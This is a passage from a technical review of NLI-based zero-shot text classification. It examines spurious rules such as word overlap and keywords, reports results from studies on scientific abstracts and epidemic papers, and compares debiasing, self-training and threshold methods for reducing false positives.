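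A stronger pretrained model is likely to do better at both inference and classification, so the straight-line relationship between them doesn't prove that learning inference improves classification. Nine of the eleven NLI models had also trained on the five datasets used for the test, whereas bart-large-mnli and the other older model had not trained on all of them. Part of the relationship could therefore reflect differences in training on this kind of pair.

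In *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification*, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues (2023) followed individual models through training and found that classification got worse while entailment accuracy was still rising.

The training data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that assigns scientific publications to fields of study. Pairs labelled as entailed joined an abstract to a sentence naming its field, such as "This example is civil engineering". Pairs in the other class joined abstracts to fields they didn't belong to. The training set had about 2.1 million pairs from 240 fields. In the classification test, the model chose among another 52 fields, held back from training, for 5,200 abstracts.

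| Model | Stage of training | Entailment accuracy | Accuracy on 52 new fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Stopped early | 96.07% | 53.90% |
| RoBERTa | Last saved version | 98.00% | 48.78% |
| BART | Stopped early | 96.59% | 52.76% |
| BART | Last saved version | 98.30% | 45.69% |

The model at first improved quickly at both entailment and classifying the new fields. After entailment accuracy reached about 96%, its classification of the new fields slowly got worse. Pàmies and colleagues suggest that the model was forgetting what the unseen labels mean.

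The researchers chose the early versions by their accuracy on the 52 new fields, which exaggerates the difference on those fields. But the decline is real, because it also appears on other data. The early version of RoBERTa beat the last version by 3.5 to 7.1 points of weighted F1 on six separate collections of scientific papers. On Yahoo topics, which are unrelated to the training data, the early version scored 59.1% and the last version 51.5%.

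The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things that both call entailment. Aarab's test pairs come from standard NLI datasets, while Pàmies and colleagues tested entailment on the same 240 fields seen in training. Their model's rise from 96% to 98% may only mean that it had learned more words that signal each field. Such knowledge could hurt performance on new fields. For instance, learning to accept "computational biology" whenever an abstract mentions proteins doesn't teach a model to recognise "nutrition".

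Aarab compared finished models of very different quality, while Pàmies and colleagues compared versions of the same model a few points apart. An NLI score can distinguish a weak model from a strong one but still be useless for choosing between models of similar quality, as the spread among Ma and colleagues' training runs also suggested. Pàmies and colleagues recommend deciding when to stop training by testing classification on held-back labels, which is the better test for a classifier that must handle new labels.

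#### A missing full stop

Pàmies and colleagues noticed by accident that bart-large-mnli was doing surprisingly badly in several of their tests. The cause was a missing full stop in their template, "This example is {label}". Adding one raised BART's scores considerably on some datasets but hardly affected their own model, RoBERTa trained on the scientific abstracts. They suggest that BART depends on the full stop because the hypotheses in its NLI training data always ended with one.

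This dependence is a spurious rule, because the full stop has no bearing on whether a label is right. The punctuation must have changed some labels' scores more than others, because an equal drop in every score would cancel when the classifier compares labels, just as a template bias would. A user who leaves out one character could get a different set of false positives.

### Sorting papers on epidemics

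In applied work, the labels often come from a coding scheme that a researcher designed for one purpose. Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026) tested an NLI model on such labels in *EpiLens*. They wanted to help epidemiologists survey a large literature quickly, for example to find which earlier studies used mobile phone data to track people's movements.

One annotator labelled 214 papers by type of paper, the continents they cover, the type of data they use and how accessible the data are. The NLI model, a DeBERTa trained on MNLI, FEVER and one other dataset, received each paper's title and abstract as the premise and "This paper is about {label}." as the hypothesis. For paper type, the model assigned the label with the highest score. For the other three categories, it could assign every label that scored above a threshold.

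The score is the Jaccard similarity between the model's labels and the annotator's, averaged over papers:

`J = |labels in both sets| / |labels in either set|`

If the annotator chose "traditional" and "simulated" and the model chose "simulated" and "mobility", J is one third. For paper type, which has only one label, J equals accuracy.

| Method | Paper type | Geography | Data type | Accessibility |
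|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.593 | 0.353 | 0.843 | 0.472 |
| Word similarity to the label (TF-IDF) | 0.407 | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.217 |
| NLI model | 0.565 | 0.709 | 0.018 | 0.354 |
| Classifier trained on labelled papers (TF-IDF with SVM) | 0.713 | 0.592 | 0.854 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, title and abstract | 0.659 | 0.807 | 0.741 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with passages from the paper | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.539 |

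The NLI model succeeded only on geography, where it beat the trained classifier without using any labelled papers. This result is also evidence that the model does more than match label words. For continents, the TF-IDF method does little more than check whether the abstract names the continent, and it scored 0.283. The NLI model scored 0.709, which must come partly from recognising that, for example, a study in Kenya is about Africa. It may do this by association rather than inference.

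The score for accessibility is low because abstracts rarely mention whether the data are available. Qwen2.5-32B scored even lower than the NLI model on the same text, but improved greatly once it was given passages from the body of the paper. Always giving the most common answer scores higher than both models when they have only the abstract, because neither has information about which answer is most common.

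#### The failure on data type

For data type, the NLI model averaged 0.018 over 214 papers, equivalent to getting fewer than four papers completely right. Missing information can't be the main reason for the low score, because Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.741 from the same titles and abstracts, although its instructions also included the annotator's definitions.

Nearly all the papers use what the coding scheme calls traditional data, such as case counts and hospital admissions, but the NLI model almost never assigned that label. Perri and colleagues attribute this to the papers' wording, because papers that rely on case counts seldom call them "traditional", while papers that use mobility or social media data usually name them. The labels for non-traditional data therefore share words with the texts they describe, unlike the "traditional" label.

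The template may have added to the problem. A study of Ebola cases isn't "about traditional" in any ordinary sense, so an NLI model should reject that sentence. Perri and colleagues tried the more natural "This paper uses {label} data", but the model still missed the traditional label and over-assigned the non-traditional ones even more than before. The word "data" may have raised the scores of all the labels because it fits almost any scientific abstract. The scoring could also have contributed if it left out the neutral logit, as the common software does.

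Most scores fell when one-sentence definitions from the coding scheme replaced the label names. This is weak evidence that the model can't use definitions. A definition that lists case counts, hospital admissions and laboratory results makes a longer claim than a single word, and a strict reader might reject it for a paper that uses only one of the three.

Perri and colleagues reached their explanation by comparing scores and considering the labels, and did not test it by editing texts. A direct test could add the words "traditional surveillance data" to an abstract that already reports case counts, which wouldn't change the correct label. If the model then accepted "traditional", the missing word would be the likely cause of the earlier rejection.

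The score of 0.018 also doesn't show how many false positives there were. A paper whose only correct label is "traditional" gets zero whether the model assigns no label or assigns "mobility", but only the second error matters to someone looking for mobility studies. The template experiment shows that the model made such errors, but not how many.

Even a few false positives would greatly reduce precision on the non-traditional labels, because those labels are so rare. Only one of 122 papers with open licences has the mobility label.

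A much larger model made several such errors. Perri and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on these 122 papers five times, and its average F1 for the mobility label was 0.264. With one true case, an F1 above zero means that the model found it, and the number of false positives follows from the score:

`F1 = 2 / (2 + false positives)`

Five false positives give an F1 of 0.286 and six give 0.25, so Gemini must have wrongly labelled five or six papers in a typical run. This number can be calculated from F1 only because the label has a single true case, and F1 doesn't show what in those papers caused the errors.

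## Attempts to remove the spurious rules

If a spurious rule causes a classifier's false positives, weakening the rule should reduce them, so each attempted repair also tests whether the rule is the cause. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because the rule may not have caused the errors, or the repair may have damaged something useful.

### Three ways to weaken the overlap rule

Ma and colleagues tried three published methods for making an NLI model rely less on word overlap. They applied each one while training BERT on MNLI, then used the resulting models as zero-shot classifiers.

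One method adds training pairs in which word order matters. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, made such pairs by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" doesn't entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", although the words are nearly the same. Adding 1,215 of these pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. BERT also improved on other structures, such as relative clauses. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the grammatical knowledge it needed but hadn't learned to use it from MNLI. Passives were an exception, as BERT got only 13% of them right after the same training.

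The other two methods come from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019). Both start with a bias-only model, a simple classifier that receives only five measures of word similarity. Three concern exact matches, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. The other two measure how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The model can do well only on pairs where these similarities are enough to predict the answer.

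Reweighting makes those pairs count for less when the main model trains. If b is the probability that the bias-only model gives a class, each pair gets the weight

`weight = 1 − b(correct class)`

The product of experts trains the main model jointly with the bias-only model, which stays fixed. It multiplies their probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to one:

`combined probability = softmax(log p + log b)`

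Here p is the main model's probability. Training changes only the main model to improve the combined prediction, and the main model is then used alone as the classifier.

Suppose the bias-only model gives a pair with high overlap a 90% probability of entailment. If the pair is an entailment, the combined probability is 90% even when the main model gives each answer 50%, so the main model gains little by learning to use overlap. If the pair is not an entailment, the main model has to give that answer a probability of 98.8% for the combined probability to reach 90%. Reweighting would give the pair a weight of 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

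The product can also overcorrect. Clark and colleagues added a clue to MNLI that was usually reliable, but random in a recognisable subset of the pairs. In that subset, the main model gave the class suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's mistakes by giving that class too little probability.

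### Better on HANS, mixed results on classification

The table shows Ma and colleagues' results. Scores are weighted F1 for emotions and situations, and accuracy for the rest. The last column is the average of their five ordinary training runs on MNLI.

| Test | Ordinary model | Altered syntax | Reweighting | Product of experts | Average of five ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 53.0 | 67.3 | 64.5 | 65.4 | – |
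| Yahoo topics | 49.1 | 47.3 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| AG News | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 63.7 |
| Snips intents | 77.6 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Film reviews | 67.5 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 68.6 |
| Emotions | 19.9 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 18.1 |
| Situations | 14.5 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 16.2 |

All three methods raised accuracy on HANS but lowered it on Yahoo, AG News and Snips. Each text in those three datasets gets exactly one label, so lower accuracy means more wrong labels. Ma and colleagues conclude that the methods brought no real improvement in classification.

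The HANS results also have a drawback that is not visible in the overall score. The next table shows how often each model accepted a non-entailed pair, by heuristic, and how often it rejected a true entailment.

| Model | False entailments: lexical overlap | False entailments: subsequence | False entailments: constituent | Missed entailments, all heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 1.2% |
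| Altered syntax | 13.2% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 9.2% |
| Reweighting | 46.9% | 59.8% | 35.0% | 23.7% |
| Product of experts | 39.0% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Training on the altered sentences nearly removed errors on similar sentences but did little about the constituent heuristic. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced errors more evenly, but models trained with these methods missed more than a fifth of the true entailments. These misses can create new false positives in a classifier that must choose one label, because it chooses a wrong label when the right one scores too low.

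### Why classification didn't improve

The methods may not have harmed topic classification. Ma and colleagues used their best overall MNLI run as the baseline and report one result per method. All three altered models did better on both Yahoo and AG News than the average of the five ordinary runs. Ordinary runs varied by more than 20 points on these datasets, so a drop of two to six points from an unusually good run could easily be chance.

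The gains on situations are harder to dismiss, because reweighting and the product of experts scored 23.5% and 22.3%, while none of the five ordinary runs exceeded 18.7%. Ma and colleagues call these gains negligible because the scores are so low. But this dataset is the most relevant one for false positives, since a text can have no label and "none" is the most common class. The gains may come from the models accepting fewer hypotheses and so assigning "none" more often, which would fit the entailments they missed on HANS. This is a guess, because Ma and colleagues don't give the number of labels these models assigned.

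The methods may not have clearly improved results because they removed the wrong rule. They target hypotheses that copy most of their words from the premise, while a label sentence usually shares only a word or two with the text. The suspected biases about "zero" and "great" don't involve word overlap. Removing a rule that classifiers seldom use would leave their results about the same, apart from random variation.

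Word overlap may also help with topics. An article that contains the word "sports" is usually about sports, so a model trained to rely less on shared words loses a useful clue. Reweighting and the product of experts may also reduce reliance on closeness in meaning, because their bias-only model measures that too. This explanation predicts losses on topics but not on film reviews, where the label word matters less, and the scores in the first table follow that pattern. However, the altered sentences penalise only mishandling of word order, yet they lowered the score on AG News more than the product of experts did.

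Ravuru and Srivastava ran a similar test in 2026 with more methods, and most of them slightly lowered accuracy on AG News for both BERT and RoBERTa. On film reviews, the best method was JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. It raised BERT's accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% and RoBERTa's from 81.2% to 84.2%, while the other methods changed BERT's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that removing shortcuts disrupts surface patterns that are useful in other tasks. The effects are small but in the same direction as the earlier ones.

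The mismatch between inference and classification could limit any repair of this kind. A command to reserve a table for four doesn't strictly entail "I want to book a restaurant", and a stricter model may score that label even lower. Accuracy on Snips fell with all three methods, by up to 6.0 points. Aarab found that several rerankers classify well despite only moderate NLI scores, so good classification doesn't require strict inference. But better inference is still useful, because the NLI models in the same benchmark classified better when they were better at inference.

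The first explanation probably accounts for most of the result, since label sentences rarely have the overlap that the methods target. A direct test would use texts that mention a label word but are not about that topic, such as a question about a "family car". If the altered models made as many false positives on these texts as the ordinary model, the methods would have failed to remove the rule that matters. If they made fewer but did worse on texts that are about the topic, overlap would have been causing errors while also helping the ordinary model classify texts correctly.

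### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Later methods depend less on a researcher choosing the right rule in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) keeps the product of experts but replaces the hand-built bias-only model with a weak model that learns the biases during its own training. *DBR* (2025) masks words that act as shortcuts and trains the model to make similar predictions with and without them.

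Román Jaimes instead changes the training data, using a language model to write new premises for SNLI. He finds suspicious two-word phrases with a score that multiplies the association between phrase and class by the logarithm of their joint count:

`score(phrase, class) = log(count) × log( p(class | phrase) / p(class) )`

The first factor keeps rare phrases from topping the list, and taking its logarithm keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from doing so. GPT-5-mini then takes a pair that contains one of the top-ranked phrases and edits only the premise, so that the pair's class changes. For example, it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, which changed "The boys are outside" from an entailment to a contradiction. Two language models must approve each edit.

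After this step, a phrase like "nobody is" no longer predicts the class in the edited set, because every hypothesis appears there with two different classes. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small further on 14,631 original pairs and the edited version of each. For each pass through the data, he also added a new, equally large random sample of ordinary SNLI pairs, meant to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. He calls this method dynamic balanced sampling.

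| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on edited set | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edited set only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Edited set with balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The gain in the last column is large, and a model that ignored the premise would score zero there. But the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles other shortcuts.

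Román Jaimes didn't test the model on classification. The design partly suits a classifier because it trains a model to give the same hypothesis different answers for different texts. It helps less with unrelated texts, because none of the edits is designed to make a pair neutral. Most pairs in a classifier are neutral, and phrases such as "is sleeping" seldom occur in label sentences. A version for classifiers could pair "This text is about politics" with both political texts and texts that only mention the word "politics".

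### Self-training on the texts to be sorted

Self-training adapts a classifier to its actual task by using its own predictions as training labels. It requires a collection of unlabeled texts like those the classifier will sort.

Gera and colleagues gave three MNLI models up to 10,000 unlabelled texts per dataset. For each label, they took the texts where that label scored highest and ranked them by its lead over the second-best label. They used the top texts, equal in number to 1% of the collection, as examples of entailment for that label, and the same texts paired with another label, chosen at random, as examples of contradiction. They trained each model on these pairs, then repeated the procedure once with the new model.

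The masking step, which hides the word closest in meaning to the assigned label, matters most on the emotion dataset ISEAR. The table shows accuracy before self-training and after both rounds.

| Model | Test | Before | Self-training without masking | Self-training with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Average of eight datasets | 61.9% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| DeBERTa | Average of eight datasets | 63.5% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
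| RoBERTa | Average of eight datasets | 57.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| BART | ISEAR | 56.0% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| DeBERTa | ISEAR | 58.5% | 52.2% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa | ISEAR | 52.0% | 48.1% | 56.7% |

Self-training without masking made all three models worse on ISEAR. Wrong training labels can't fully explain the drop, because the models trained with masking started from the same first-round labels and improved. The drop fits the earlier explanation that unmasked training makes a model rely on giveaway words. This is some of the best evidence that a keyword rule can harm classification, although the rule may have become strong only during self-training.

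Another test shows that the original predictions weren't based on keywords alone. Gera and colleagues chose training texts by how close their words were to the label, without using the model's predictions. After one round of training on these texts, BART was less accurate than before on four of the eight datasets. If BART had made its confident predictions only by matching related words, these texts should have worked about as well as texts chosen using those predictions.

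Part of the improvement may be unrelated to keywords. Each label gets the same number of training texts, as long as the model assigns it often enough, so an overused label loses its advantage during training. Training also exposes the models to the template, which hardly occurs in MNLI. Self-training BART on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia topics, raised its accuracy on 20 Newsgroups by 11 points, compared with 19 points for training on 20 Newsgroups itself. But training on a poorly matched task can lower accuracy. Training on Amazon reviews lowered it by 19 points on ISEAR.

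*LIME* labels the collection with bart-large-mnli, discards labels with a confidence below 50%, and trains a separate BERT classifier on the rest.

| Dataset | NLI classifier, micro F1 | BERT trained on its labels, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 News (five topics) | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| AG News | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| DBpedia | 80.1% | 92.2% |

These gains show only that BERT corrected more errors than it added, although the paper takes them as evidence that training doesn't amplify errors in the labels. If the NLI model confidently gives the label "family" to every text about family cars, those texts become training examples and BERT can learn the mistake as a rule. The average can rise even if a few labels get more false positives, and ruling this out would require separate precision figures for each label.

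Older methods that start from keywords are also nearly as accurate at classifying topics. X-Class, which collects words that indicate each topic from the documents, scored 85.7% on AG News and 91.3% on DBpedia. High scores on these datasets therefore don't show that a classifier has stopped relying on keywords.

Anyone copying the 50% threshold should check how the software calculates confidence. The printed formula applies a softmax to the entailment probabilities, which lie between zero and one. With the four labels of AG News, the highest possible confidence would then be

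`e / (e + 3) = 47.5%`

so a 50% threshold would discard every text. The experiments must have used a different calculation, perhaps a softmax over the logits as in the Transformers pipeline.

*PESCO* (2023) combines self-training with contrastive learning, which trains a model to bring matching texts closer together and move others apart. Newer work also takes the first labels from generative models. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) uses topics chosen by FLAN-T5 as training labels. If an answer isn't on the list of labels or the software can't read it, the text gets the label "world" on AG News and "society" on Yahoo. This default turns unusable answers into false positives for one label, which later training could reinforce.

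Self-training also makes the method less flexible. LIME's final BERT classifier can't handle a new label without retraining. Gera and colleagues keep the NLI format but assume every text has exactly one label, and they caution that texts with several labels may need a different way of choosing examples.

### Templates, "none" and thresholds

Some repairs change only how the model is used. Averaging the scores from several label sentences makes the result depend less on any single wording. *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification than Target-Language Prompts* (2024) does this with six synonyms for each emotion. A bias attached to one word then has only a sixth of its effect on the average, but a bias that all six words share remains. Yin and colleagues got their best results by combining the label's name with its definition in an ensemble of the RTE, FEVER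 and MNLI models. In hate speech detection, fixed rules that combine different hypotheses removed many false positives, but also some true positives.

A "none" option prevents the classifier from choosing the best of several bad labels. It works better as a rule, "assign no label if every score is low", than as another label sentence, since no text entails "This text is about none". The option may matter a great deal, since the RTE model led on situations partly because it recognised "none". But that comparison is between different models, so adding the option to a single model could have a smaller effect.

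The classifier answers "none" when no label's score reaches a threshold, and setting that threshold requires labelled texts. A separate threshold for each label can correct a bias that raises that label's score on every text, but it can't always correct a keyword rule. For example, if a question about a family car scores 0.95 for "family" and a real family problem scores 0.90, any threshold that excludes the first also excludes the second.

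The closest measurement of how labelled data helps comes from using it to choose among training runs. Ma and colleagues chose runs using 3,600 labelled articles from two AG News classes and tested them on the other two. Accuracy ranged from 69.6% to 77.4%, compared with 50.0% to 77.7% on all four classes without this step. The labelled data mostly helped them avoid bad models, and the best result was no higher.

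Setting a threshold may take fewer texts, depending on how rare the label is. If a label applies to 1% of a collection, a random sample of 200 texts will contain about two true cases, too few to set a threshold. Checking 100 texts that the classifier has given the label is more useful. If half of them are labeled correctly, the estimated precision has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Finding missed texts requires another sample from those below the threshold, and a classifier with twenty labels would need these checks for each one.

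A classifier with a tuned threshold is still zero-shot in the sense that nobody trained it on the labels, and a user can still add a label by writing a sentence. But the new label starts without a threshold or an estimate of its false positives. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) also counts self-training on unlabelled texts as zero-shot, which is reasonable, since people provide only the label names. People who have labelled a hundred texts per label could also train an ordinary classifier on them. Such a classifier beat the NLI model in three of the four categories in Perri and colleagues' test on epidemic papers.
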